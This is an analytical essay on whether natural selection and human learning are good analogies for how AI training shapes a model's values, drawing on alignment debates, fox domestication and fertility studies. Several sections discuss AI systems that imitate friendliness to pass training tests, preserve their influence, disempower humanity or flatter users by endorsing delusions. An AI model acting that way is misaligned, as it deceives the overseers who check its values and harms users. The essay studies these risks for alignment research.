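The AI researcher Nora Belrose answered that the target is somewhat indeterminate, but is roughly to learn the things that contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, sex drive, fear of death and a taste for sugary and fatty foods. She thinks people seem "pretty well aligned" by that standard. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI risk, thought the lesson was that when alignment is too hard, you can switch to easier targets until you find one that is easy enough. He added that evolution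 could do this safely because it had millions or billions of "training runs", and a failure in any one was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

Belrose replied that people easily learn to value food, love and revenge because these bring frequent feedback within a lifetime, and that an agent built by evolution should expect to have such values. Wei Dai offered the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a counterexample. Bostrom seems to care about avoiding waste on an astronomical scale in the far future, but he cannot have had much feedback about it. Belrose attributed such concerns to thousands of years of cultural development and suggested that developers could train AI to imitate the human thinking that leads to them.

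Bartosik's question exposes a weakness in Belrose's standard. Belrose defines the target by listing things that people already want, so naturally people do well by it. Pope instead uses the activation of people's reward circuitry, a standard that does not depend on what they turn out to value, and says that people fail to maximise it. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them maximal reward and killed someone they loved. By this measure, human learning is another case in which the learner does not adopt the criterion that shaped it. If it is a better precedent than evolution, that would have to be because its results are easier to foresee.

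### How much weight evolution deserves

When predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, Pope would give about 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from human learning and about 4 per cent to evidence from human evolution. The remaining 36 per cent or so would go to all other sources, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and current results in machine learning. He called this estimate "not very deeply considered".

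About three years after the post, a commenter, wolajacy, argued that evolution deserved significantly more than 4 per cent because it worked across a far larger range of cognitive ability. It produced both ants and people, whereas human learning occurs only in humans, whose abilities differ far less. If developers build an AI as far above people as people are above ants, evolution has covered a jump that large, but no person's upbringing has. Wolajacy also noted that learning within a lifetime can raise ability much less than evolution can.

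This objection is right that the human evidence has a gap. Pope guesses that a person's values would mostly survive a great increase in power, but he has no case of a person who became vastly more intelligent. But the evolutionary record is less helpful here than it looks. It covers many levels of ability but only one at which a creature could understand inclusive fitness, so it gives a single observation of what happens to a creature's goals once it has that understanding. Each increase in ability also came with changes to the reward circuitry, so it is hard to say what greater intelligence alone would have done to an animal's goals.

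A single percentage also hides that the same evidence can be strong on one question and weak on another. Pope's low figure is a reasonable response to the strong reading of the classical argument, but it does not count against the weak reading, which needs only one counterexample.

In a later edit to the post, Pope wrote that he had learned more about deep-learning theory and that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards current results in machine learning, but he gave no new figures. He also came to reject the evolution analogy more strongly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), he extended the comparison from values to abilities and argued that human abilities grew rapidly for reasons specific to evolution. After Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, published a critique, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope replied that it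 was also a mistake to try to "rescue" human evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. In a note in the AXRP transcript, he wrote that the human failure to value fitness "arose for reasons that don't seem relevant to deep learning". Counting cases cannot justify moving from a weight of 4 per cent to the view that evolution is irrelevant, so this stronger view has to depend on his claims about mechanisms.

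Pope is more cautious about what human learning shows. Filan asked him what shard theory itself contributed to his optimism about AI, since much of it seemed to come from experiments on language models. Pope answered that the theory shows that prediction combined with reinforcement learning is the kind of process that can produce real values, so developers who use it are not doomed from the start. He did not think the theory supported much more than that, because evil people learned their values by the same process as everyone else.

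## The selective-breeding case: training has a breeder who corrects it

AI developers choose the training data and the reward, watch how the system behaves, and train it again if they dislike the result. Some researchers therefore compare them to animal breeders, who decide which traits they want and change course when a litter disappoints them. Nobody chose inclusive fitness as the standard for human ancestors, and nobody chooses which experiences a child's brain will find rewarding. If the comparison with breeders is right, dogs may be a better model for AI than humans who use contraception.

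### What developers can do and natural selection cannot

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, compared training to selective breeding. Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, which means willingness to let others correct you or switch you off. He thought the people it produced would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he expected it to break down only far beyond current human abilities.

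The breeding case is a thought experiment from a list that Christiano described as mostly stated without argument. It depends on another claim in the list, that developers can keep training as ability rises and don't need to leap from low intelligence to high. Selection would then never fall behind the way it did when people invented contraception. In the same post, Christiano still saw a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, but he thought the comparison with evolution should support a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's.

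The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on similar grounds in 2025. Natural selection, he wrote, was not trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas developers will try to do the equivalent. He listed four things they can do:

- They can watch a system in many environments, including ones they design to bring out its faults.
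- They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, while selection had to pick among randomly varying genomes.
- They can look inside the network, at least partially, with interpretability tools.
- They can train away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which selection rewarded.

MacAskill's last point is more modest than the common optimistic argument that AI will have no human-like drive for dominance because natural selection will not have produced it. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, attributes that argument to Zador and LeCun (2019). MacAskill's point requires only that developers can notice such a drive and select against it.

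MacAskill accepts the weak reading of the classical argument, that training a system for something does not automatically make the system want it, but he rejects the strong reading. He argued that we can infer little from the fact that most possible goals are bad, just as we can infer little about where an aimed shot will land from the number of directions in which a gun can miss. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the size of the space of possible goals is a poor argument by itself. He thinks the argument also needs the claim that developers' pressure towards good goals is weak. The disagreement is therefore about how well developers can direct training towards good goals.

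### From dogs to language models

The LessWrong post on selective breeding that condensed the book's chapter into the condom example develops the comparison in more detail. It starts by noting that breeders control the environment as well as choosing the parents. The wolves that became dogs lived in places people had made, where their success depended partly on getting along with people. Likewise, developers choose the pretraining text and design the tasks and rewards for later training.

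Breeding produced dogs that get on fairly well with people. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. But the author doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might love having an owner so much that it replaced humanity with better owners. Much like Christiano, the author suggests breeding for good aims and intelligence together and stopping often to check.

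The post argues that gradient descent has two advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to the examples. And a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion, while a language model can describe this at length. The author grants that a network can contain a concept that doesn't affect its motives, but thinks later training can connect the two. For example, when a model recognises that a distressed user holds an irrational belief, this often leads it to steer the user gently back to reality. That is evidence of a connection in one kind of conversation, but it doesn't show that the connection would survive in very different situations.

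### The farm foxes

Nobody recorded how wolves became dogs, but there is a domestication experiment on foxes, a related species. In the 1950s, Dmitry Belyaev of the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk set out to test whether selecting for tameness alone would produce the bodily changes typical of domestic animals, according to *Evolution and Domestication* (Oxford University Press). He reasoned that hormones probably regulate tameness and aggression, so selecting calm animals would also select for differences in physiology. According to *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he persuaded a fox farm's operator to breed some of the less aggressive foxes.

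Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, described the method in 1999. Starting when each pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team graded each fox at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the next class put up with handling, and those above them wagged their tails and whined. The team later added an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people. The team usually bred no more than about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females. The foxes lived in cages and met people only briefly, so that differences in upbringing would not explain the grades.

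Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and between 70 and 80 per cent by the late 1990s.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in 2020 that the experiment had not begun with wild animals. The founders came from fur farms and descended from foxes that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the nineteenth century. Some of the physical changes credited to Belyaev's selection, such as white patches, were already present in those farm foxes. The objection weakens the claim that selecting for tameness also produces a set of physical traits. It matters less for the comparison with AI, since the share of elite foxes still rose under selection. But the earlier breeding may have made the foxes easier to tame, so the speed of the change is a poor guide to how quickly selection could tame a wild population.

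Selection seems to have changed something deeper than the foxes' behaviour, perhaps what they wanted. Trut reported that after twelve generations, the tame foxes' baseline levels of stress hormones were only slightly more than half those of a control group. A fox that had stopped biting but was still frightened would not have such low levels. Elite foxes also sought people out, which selection against biting alone would not explain.

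There is less evidence from outside the farm. Several tame foxes escaped for days, and all eventually came back. They may have missed people, but Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild, so hunger would explain their return equally well. No one has observed a tame fox with power over its keepers, either. The experiment supports the first part of Christiano's claim, that breeding can produce friendliness across a familiar range of behaviour, but it doesn't test the part about greater abilities. Foxes and dogs are also favourable examples, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species.

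### How careful the breeders will be

Zack Davis, who wrote the dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia, asked MIRI how it would answer Christiano. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI staff member who is not a technical researcher, gave his own answer. He argued that selection acts only on features that someone or something checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey see orange poorly, so nothing selected against a colour that is conspicuous to us. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for their faces, and the dogs have trouble breathing. Sabien added that a dog breeder at least starts with a dog, whose nature limits how strange the result can be. A neural network has no such starting point, so he expects more surprises from it.

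Davis replied with Simplicia's point that developers can supply billions of examples. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English. Sabien thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed to know which examples to choose.

The pug supports a slightly different worry from Sabien's. Breeders could hear pugs wheeze but kept breeding flat faces because buyers liked them, so the failure was at least partly one of priorities. The LessWrong post on breeding mentions a similar problem in AI. Training a model to be enjoyable to talk to can lead it to endorse a user's delusions, and customers will pay for an assistant that flatters them.

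Harms has this kind of worry about MacAskill's argument. He accepts that careful training can make a system somewhat robust to new conditions but doubts that developers will do it. At a minimum, he wants them to choose a clear goal that would not cause a catastrophe if the system pursued it with unexpected power. He also wants them to train in many environments, some of them adversarial, then test in strange new ones where they can check the right answer, and start again from scratch if the system fails. Harms predicts that the company that builds the first AI with general human-level abilities will not focus on this robustness.

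In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger (2025) of MIRI also concedes that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but he thinks these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He complains that developers fix visible symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, a safeguard may work in English but fail when the user switches to Portuguese. Similarly, a breeder who does not know why an animal bites may breed out only the biting that happens during the test.

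Bensinger says the book's view is that present work on the problem is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, even with extra time and help from later AI systems. He has put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, far below the near-certainty of the book's title.

### Gillen's reply on behalf of the book

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, argues that MacAskill's criticism misses the chapter's argument. In MacAskill's summary, the chapter infers directly from sucralose and birth control that a superintelligence's goals will be unpredictable and wrong. Gillen thinks the chapter uses the analogy, together with examples from AI, only to show that the preferences a single training run produces depend on the training environment in complicated ways that nobody understands well. By a single run he means gradient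 descent on a set of training data, without people examining the results and making changes.

Gillen sets out the further premises that the book's argument needs: some of these complications are hard to detect, some are hard to fix, and others appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, reflected on and corrected itself, or built new AIs. The book's conclusion that removing all the complications is unrealistic depends on these premises. MacAskill's four advantages mostly belong to the whole process of development, in which people inspect a system and adjust it. Gillen accepts that they could count as replies to the premises about detecting and fixing problems, but says that they don't address the hardest complications.

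One critic answered that the book never distinguishes carefully between a single run and the whole process, and that few readers would take it as Gillen does. Gillen's version is the stronger argument, whether or not most readers will find it in the book. But if evolution shows only that an unsupervised run has complicated results, it supports only the weak reading, and the case for doom rests on claims about what the breeder, who supervises training, will miss.

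### Options that no breeder can test

Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution remains the better analogy because humans gained much more control over their environment after selection had shaped them. Hunter-gatherers could do little to change their surroundings, but their descendants can redesign food, sex and reproduction. An AI that goes from answering questions to being able to seize power would undergo the same kind of change. The participant considered it "essentially guaranteed" that such a system would find better ways to satisfy its preferences outside human control.

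Some algebra shows why careful breeding might not help. Write P(a) for how strongly the system favours action a, and T(a) for how good the action is by its developers' standard. Suppose that P and T differ by at most ε on every available action. If the system picks the action a that it favours most, and b is the action that its developers would most like, then

T(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ T(b) − 2ε

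The developers lose at most 2ε, so a close proxy is good enough. But breeding can make ε small only on the kinds of action that breeders can observe or reliably generalise to. When new actions become available, the system will look for those with the highest P, including any where T is very low, as with sucralose.

Developers cannot easily test the most important new options in advance. Giving a general one battalion at a time does not reveal what he would do with the whole army, and a person told that he is now emperor of the galaxy would not believe it. Christiano's gradual training helps with abilities that grow by degrees, but it helps less with an option that has no chance of working until the day it would succeed. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments.

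But "essentially guaranteed" is too strong. More options can only raise the highest available P, but the option that scores highest need not be bad for people. Parents who become rich have many more ways to please themselves, yet most still spend money on their children. The argument shows that good behaviour with few options does not guarantee good behaviour with many. Whether the behaviour carries over depends on which goals the system learned.

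### What a well-bred system would know and want

If training resembles breeding, AI systems should commonly understand their training objective without caring about it, and this should often be harmless. If the people in Christiano's breeding programme learned how their breeders scored them, they would understand the score without wanting to maximise it, and would go on being kind because they cared about other people. The breeders would have no reason to object to that, but they would have reason to worry about a person who understood that they wanted kindness and did not care about being kind.

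Animal breeding can't show how often selective breeding produces that failure, because no fox ever worked out what its breeders were testing for, as a capable AI might. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, beyond some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. Suppose a programme starts with equal numbers of sincerely friendly candidates and candidates that only imitate friendliness, and both kinds always pass the test. After selection the ratio is still one to one, however strict the test was.

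To do better, developers need either a training process that tends to produce sincere candidates or a test that imitators fail. Christiano is wary about the training process, since he expects a system to learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than a general habit of niceness. He is more hopeful about the test, because he thinks researchers can study deliberate deception before it becomes dangerous. MacAskill's interpretability tools would also provide such a test if they could distinguish a friendly motive from an imitation of one.

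The breeding comparison therefore predicts that a system will usually come to care about something close to what its developers selected for, as long as they can tell the real trait from a faked one. Dog and fox breeding doesn't support any prediction about a system that understands the test well enough to fake the trait.

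## Do people in fact fail to pursue fitness?

Pope accepts that people do not pursue inclusive fitness and disputes only what this implies about AI. Other critics of the classical argument also dispute the claim about people. They count humans among natural selection's successes, because about eight billion people are alive, most adults have or want children, and parents give up a great deal for them.

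### Offers that people refuse

In the 2022 post where Soares imagined killing someone and using their atoms to spread their genes, he also described a milder offer. A visitor proposes to remove your enjoyment of scenery and art. That enjoyment once helped people settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the visitor will install a module that does the same job better by calculation. If you object that loving art makes you more attractive to partners, the visitor will raise your attractiveness enough to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He asks readers to check whether their own objections have anything to do with how many descendants they will have.

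Fear of death doesn't explain his answer to the lethal offer either. He would gladly let something kill and replace him if it used his atoms to pursue what he really values, partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long. He grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, since selection would probably have found it already, but his claim is about what people want.

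People might refuse a strange offer for many reasons, so their choices in real situations are better evidence. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* uses such evidence to defend the opposite view. Couples who could have protected sex indefinitely often stop using contraception because they want a child. Some go through IVF, which has the cost and discomfort of reproduction without the pleasure of sex. These choices would make no sense if people wanted only the pleasure.

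A commenter on that post gave figures for sperm donation, an example that Yudkowsky and Soares also use. He said that a man in a large city can father hundreds of children through clinics or private arrangements, for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two children, so he estimated that they pass up a fitness gain of more than 10,000 per cent. By comparison, the ability to digest milk in adulthood gave carriers an advantage of about 5 per cent, and that is the strongest selection researchers have found in recent human evolution.

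The commenter exaggerates how many men could make this gain. Demand for donated sperm is limited, so if every man volunteered, few would have many more children than they do now. But Britain has a shortage of donors, so a man deciding today could have many more descendants with little effort, and very few men donate. Together with the demand for IVF, this suggests that people want children to bring up, and usually only a few, whereas someone pursuing fitness would be delighted to have a hundred children whom other people raised.

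### Whether small families pay off

Having few children might still be a good way to have many descendants. Parents of two can spend more on each child than parents of four, and the two may prosper and have large families themselves. Parents of two will have as many grandchildren as parents of four only if their children have twice as many children each.

In the past, having more children sometimes meant worse prospects for each of them. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of this trade-off among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, from church registers covering three generations. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of industrial societies considered whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run, but did not examine people's actual behaviour.

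In 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues analyzed data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but they did not have more grandchildren.

A Swedish study, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012), followed families for longer. It covered 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. It estimated each person's fitness by multiplying each descendant's expected number of future children by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then adding up the results. A grandchild, whose relatedness is ¼, would add 0.4 if she were expected to have 1.6 more children.

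Children from small families did achieve higher status. People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These advantages were greatest in families that were already well off, and most persisted, though weaker, for two more generations.

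Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even in the largest families. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their number of descendants. Growing up in a large family did not reduce fitness either, as people from families of seven or more children had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two.

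Goodman and colleagues followed one cohort from one part of Sweden, and parents of large families may have differed from other parents in unmeasured ways. The researchers also counted only direct descendants and left out help given to relatives. But a woman's relatedness is ¼ to a niece or nephew and ½ to her own child, so she would need to bring about two extra nieces or nephews to make up for each child she didn't have. With an average of only 1.7 children per person, few people can have made up their losses this way.

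Kaplan's explanation is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families to achieve them, because wealth and status used to improve children's chances of surviving and reproducing. Wealth and status now make little difference to those chances, since almost all children survive and most adults can afford to have some. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) attributes the regulation of fertility in traditional societies to a psychology and physiology that evolved together. In focus groups that Kaplan's team held in Albuquerque in 1991, many men said that the money and time needed to raise a child limited their families. Several men from large families remembered children sharing a bedroom, and thought that each child now needed their own.

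Kaplan and Lancaster, in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, suspect that people began to depart from maximising fitness as soon as they had wealth to pass on, such as cattle or land. Families with an estate to protect sometimes made sons marry late or not at all. If they are right, the departure began well before the modern contraception that Yudkowsky emphasises.

Studies disagree about whether richer men in modern societies have more children. Kaplan and Lancaster report that men with more wealth or power had more children in preindustrial societies, but that studies of modern societies find no such link or the reverse. Hopcroft (2022) cites studies from the United States, Britain and three Nordic countries in which higher-income men have more biological children than other men, while higher-income women have fewer than other women. Money may still help men reproduce,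 but that doesn't mean rich men have nearly as many children as they could.

Low fertility is also an imperfect measure of what people want. American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990 who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, compared with 1.43 for those with graduate degrees. Almost all of the effect of education comes from marrying and having children later, and Kaplan and Lancaster note that people who wait can end up with fewer children than they wanted.

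### Fitness, traits and people like ourselves

The Swedish figures show that people fall short of the fitness they could achieve. Whether this is a failure of evolution depends on what evolution selected for. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argued in 2023 that selection favours traits rather than fitness itself, which is a measure of how strongly a trait is favoured.

Sotala imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. At the start, 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant. He lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the pale variant's share rises to 67.5 per cent. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but Sotala is breeding for pale moths, just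 as Simplicia's farmer breeds cows for milk.

In the wild, the trait that selection favours can change. Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Sotala agrees with Simplicia that selection gave people many separate desires, which they still have. Culture and circumstances affect which of these they act on. He points out that some hunter-gatherers practise infanticide, so a desire for sex without a desire to keep children alive was never enough to produce descendants. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents had or wanted children.

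One commenter replied that animals that move from a cold place to a warm one are first selected for long fur and then for short fur, but for fitness all along. Sotala describes the same history differently, and no fact about moths or people could show which description is right. People match the target almost by definition if it is the set of desires that selection left in them, as they match Belrose's list, but if it is fitness, the Uppsala data show how far they fall short.

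Another commenter argued that the AI risk argument does not need a single target. Drives such as curiosity and fear of death do not prescribe particular actions, so people can satisfy them in ways their ancestors never could, such as eradicating smallpox. An AI with equally general drives might also behave in ways nobody had seen in training. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. But they would have approved because they shared the wish. Continuity in an AI's motives would reassure people only if they had understood those motives correctly.

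A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which urges people to stop using the evolution argument, makes a stronger claim about humans. It argues that most people want a future with many people who are physically and mentally similar to themselves, and that this amounts to wanting to spread their genes. The argument depends on what counts as a gene. If selection favoured copies of a molecule, animals should make spare copies of their DNA in every cell, which would take almost no resources. According to the post, they don't because fitness depends on producing new individuals with the parent's traits.

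This is a good reply to one part of the classical case. Parents who let doctors replace their child's DNA with other machinery would not be abandoning fitness if the child kept their heritable traits and could pass them on. But the post's broader claim does not follow. Selection favours some variants over others within a population, whereas someone who hopes that people like us will flourish can be just as pleased if other people have children and they have none. That hope gives a man no reason to donate to a sperm bank.

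### Counting genes, people or species

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, measures evolution's success by the number of humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he gives a typical species of great ape a score of 1 and estimates that humans score more than 10,000. He thinks Soares's complaint that people do not reason about fitness concerns a detail of the design, when only the score matters. If intelligence usually turned species away from reproducing, he would also expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and he knows of none. But no other species is known to have built a civilisation, so the absence of ruins is weak evidence.

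The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, rather than favouring large populations. He described a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, though each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each organism has one parent and that a share p of the population carries A. Non-carriers leave 1 − 0.2p surviving offspring each, and carriers leave 5 per cent more than that. This advantage holds at every p, so A spreads until every organism carries it. Each organism then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 surviving offspring, and the population shrinks by 16 per cent every generation, which may drive the species to extinction.

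Cannell replied that groups and species also multiply or die out, and that selection at these larger scales works against genes like A. TekhneMakre thought this selection was far weaker than selection within a species. Their disagreement is factual, but resolving it would not settle the argument about humans. Humans are a great success by Cannell's measure, which is the number of people alive. But a person who has two children and could have had ten has much lower fitness than she could have had, and she may carry gene variants that are becoming rarer even while the population grows.

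Whether humans understand fitness without caring about it is a question about individual people, because only they have motives and can understand fitness. A large population does not show that its members want to be numerous. One commenter who agreed with Cannell suggested measuring success by total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans on that measure. Cattle do so well because farmers breed them for food, regardless of what the cattle want.

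Human numbers may not stay high either. According to Goodman and colleagues, more than half the world's population already had below-replacement fertility in 2012, or fewer than about 2.1 children per woman. Some of Cannell's commenters expect low fertility to correct itself because groups that have more children will replace those that have fewer. Another doubts this because culture has been reducing family size faster than selection can increase it. Who is right depends on future births, whichever definition of success is used.

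### An AI that cared about us as we care about descendants

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argues that for the past 10,000 years or so, people have reshaped the world mostly according to what their brains value, and the result scores very high on evolutionary fitness. He concludes that the difference between those values and fitness cannot have mattered much.

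TekhneMakre answered that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that the power it gave them produced more people for a time. Almost any goal would have made them seek power. He would judge what people want by what they do once they no longer need to pursue something else first. Many then avoid having children they could easily raise, and he hopes to end the system in which DNA copies multiply. Cannell objected that calling the population growth temporary assumed the disaster the argument was supposed to prove. But TekhneMakre's evidence about motives does not depend on a forecast, because people already say what they want and act on it.

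Cannell and TekhneMakre each conceded something in the dialogue. Cannell agreed that individuals vary widely in how strongly they pursue fitness, though he thought some pursue it hard, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm even without pay. TekhneMakre thought there were very few such people. TekhneMakre also withdrew the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, since evolution is not an agent and has no wishes for the long-run future. He replaced it with "selection-misalignment", his term for what happens when a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a capable planner that tries to achieve another. Cannell's population figures don't refute this version of the argument, because it concerns what the planner is trying to do.

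A reader then asked Cannell to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare, relative to its other values, as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their number of descendants. Cannell said this would not be a success, at least compared with the futures he expects. In the dialogue, he had likened such an AI to one medieval person who takes over the world by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of fitness at 50 to 90 per cent, leaving what he considered a high risk of doom.

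The sperm donation example suggests an even less favourable answer. Most men will not give up a few afternoons for a hundred more descendants. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare would pass up enormous benefits to people whenever providing them meant giving up a little of something it liked better. If it cared about people as most parents care about the children they already have, people's prospects would be much better. The reader's question is about the first kind of caring, since it asks about the number of descendants.

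Cannell's optimism depends on there being many AIs. If each cares even slightly about people and their other goals conflict, he expects the conflicting goals to cancel out and the shared concern for people to remain. This works only if the other goals differ from one AI to the next. AIs with similar training may have the same faults, and adding more AIs would not cancel out those faults. Human indifference to fitness is often shared in this way. For example, Britain remains short of sperm donors although millions of men there could volunteer.

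## Could natural selection have made people care about fitness?

Even if most people neglect their fitness, that is weak evidence about AI training unless natural selection could have made them care. Pope argues that it could not, because no human ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness. This is the last of his five reasons for relying on human learning instead of evolution, and someone who thinks that gradient descent works much like selection could still accept this argument. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky agrees that our ancestors lacked the concept.

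### No concept, so nothing to select

Pope's argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing in the lives of ancestral humans would have led them to the abstract idea of inclusive fitness, so none of them had it.
2. People cannot come to value something they have no idea of.
3. Ancestral humans therefore did not differ in how much they valued inclusive fitness. None of them valued it at all.
4. Selection can change a trait only if individuals differ in it.
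5. Selection therefore could not have made people value inclusive fitness, however useful that would have been.

Turner gives the reason for the second step in a private message that Pope quotes. If values form when reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, reward cannot strengthen thoughts about fitness in a person who has none, even if that person's descendants will one day be able to think about fitness.

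A simple model shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose that a share p of the population values fitness, that these people leave 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, and that their children inherit the motive. In one generation the share changes by

Δp = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp)

With an advantage of 10 per cent (s = 0.1), the motive would spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in just under 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. But if nobody has the motive to begin with (p = 0), selection can't spread it, no matter how large the advantage is.

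However, every new trait starts with no carriers. Few if any adults could digest milk until mutations made it possible, and then the ability spread. So Pope's argument also requires that no likely mutation would have made anyone value fitness. A mutation might have done this either by building the concept of fitness into the brain from birth or by attaching a motive to a concept of fitness that the brain learns for itself.

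### Building the concept in

On the first possibility, Pope quotes a 2019 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues use the length of the description a goal requires to measure how hard it is to give a mind that goal. For food or pain the description can be short, because the senses supply most of the information. If a gene makes sugar taste good, the child can learn which things contain sugar. But nothing that early humans saw or felt would have let them infer that DNA exists or how their actions affected their fitness. To make them care about fitness, the genome would have had to contain a model of DNA and of the many things that affect reproduction.

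Such a mind would also have made decisions slowly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she should avoid stubbing her toe, she would have to work out that an injury now would slightly lower her chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas an ordinary child knows immediately because it hurts.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay argues that a mind trying to maximise fitness would need to know a great deal. It would have to track shared genetic variation within a breeding population rather than count all shared genes, since by his figure people share 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees. Biologists have only recently understood some other causes of reproductive success, such as trading favours with non-relatives, and he thinks an agent that tried to maximise fitness without this knowledge would "fall flat on its face".

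Caring about fitness does not require a model of DNA. Hamilton's rule uses only relatedness, benefit and cost, and someone who wanted as many descendants and close relatives as possible would be pursuing something very close to inclusive fitness. But a genome would still have to encode the concept of a descendant for a newborn brain that cannot yet recognise its mother.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the 2026 post that says most people want their genes to spread, argues that selection had no hope of instilling any highly abstract goal, because no genome could guarantee that an organism will want such a goal as an adult, whatever environment it grows up in. The post compares the genome to the network design and training settings that developers choose before training starts. Nobody tries to give an AI its goals through those alone, so the post considers selection's failure to instil a goal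 through the genome very weak evidence about training. But the post does not prove that selection could not have made people care about fitness, and selection would not have needed a guarantee. A gene that made people somewhat more likely to value fitness could have spread if it helped them reproduce.

### Finding a learned concept in the brain

Turner argued in 2022 that the second possibility is also much harder than it sounds. He compared the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but the developer cannot know before training which parts of the network will hold the concept, so she cannot write a program in advance that rewards the AI for thinking about trees. If the cortex starts out more or less random, as Turner thinks likely, the same problem applies to genes. A child will learn what death is, but genes cannot build a circuit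 that detects when she is thinking about it, because they do not determine where in her brain the concept will form.

Sensory signals are easier for genes to use. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to the reward circuitry.

Learned concepts may also end up in roughly the same place in everyone, but Turner answers that brain functions are laid out very differently in people born blind. A circuit wired to detect thoughts about other people where they occur in sighted brains would be connected to the wrong place in a blind person's brain. Yet blind people care about others, so either the circuit does not exist or it is not an important reason why people care.

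Turner has changed his mind several times about how likely he is to be wrong. At first he put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Turner took this as a warning that calling a behaviour innate can hide how it develops.

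In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30 per cent, because researchers had discovered gradient routing, a way of training a network so that what it learns from chosen data ends up in a chosen region. If brains do something similar, genes could encode roughly where some concepts are located. Turner says this seems possible but doesn't claim that anyone has found it in the brain.

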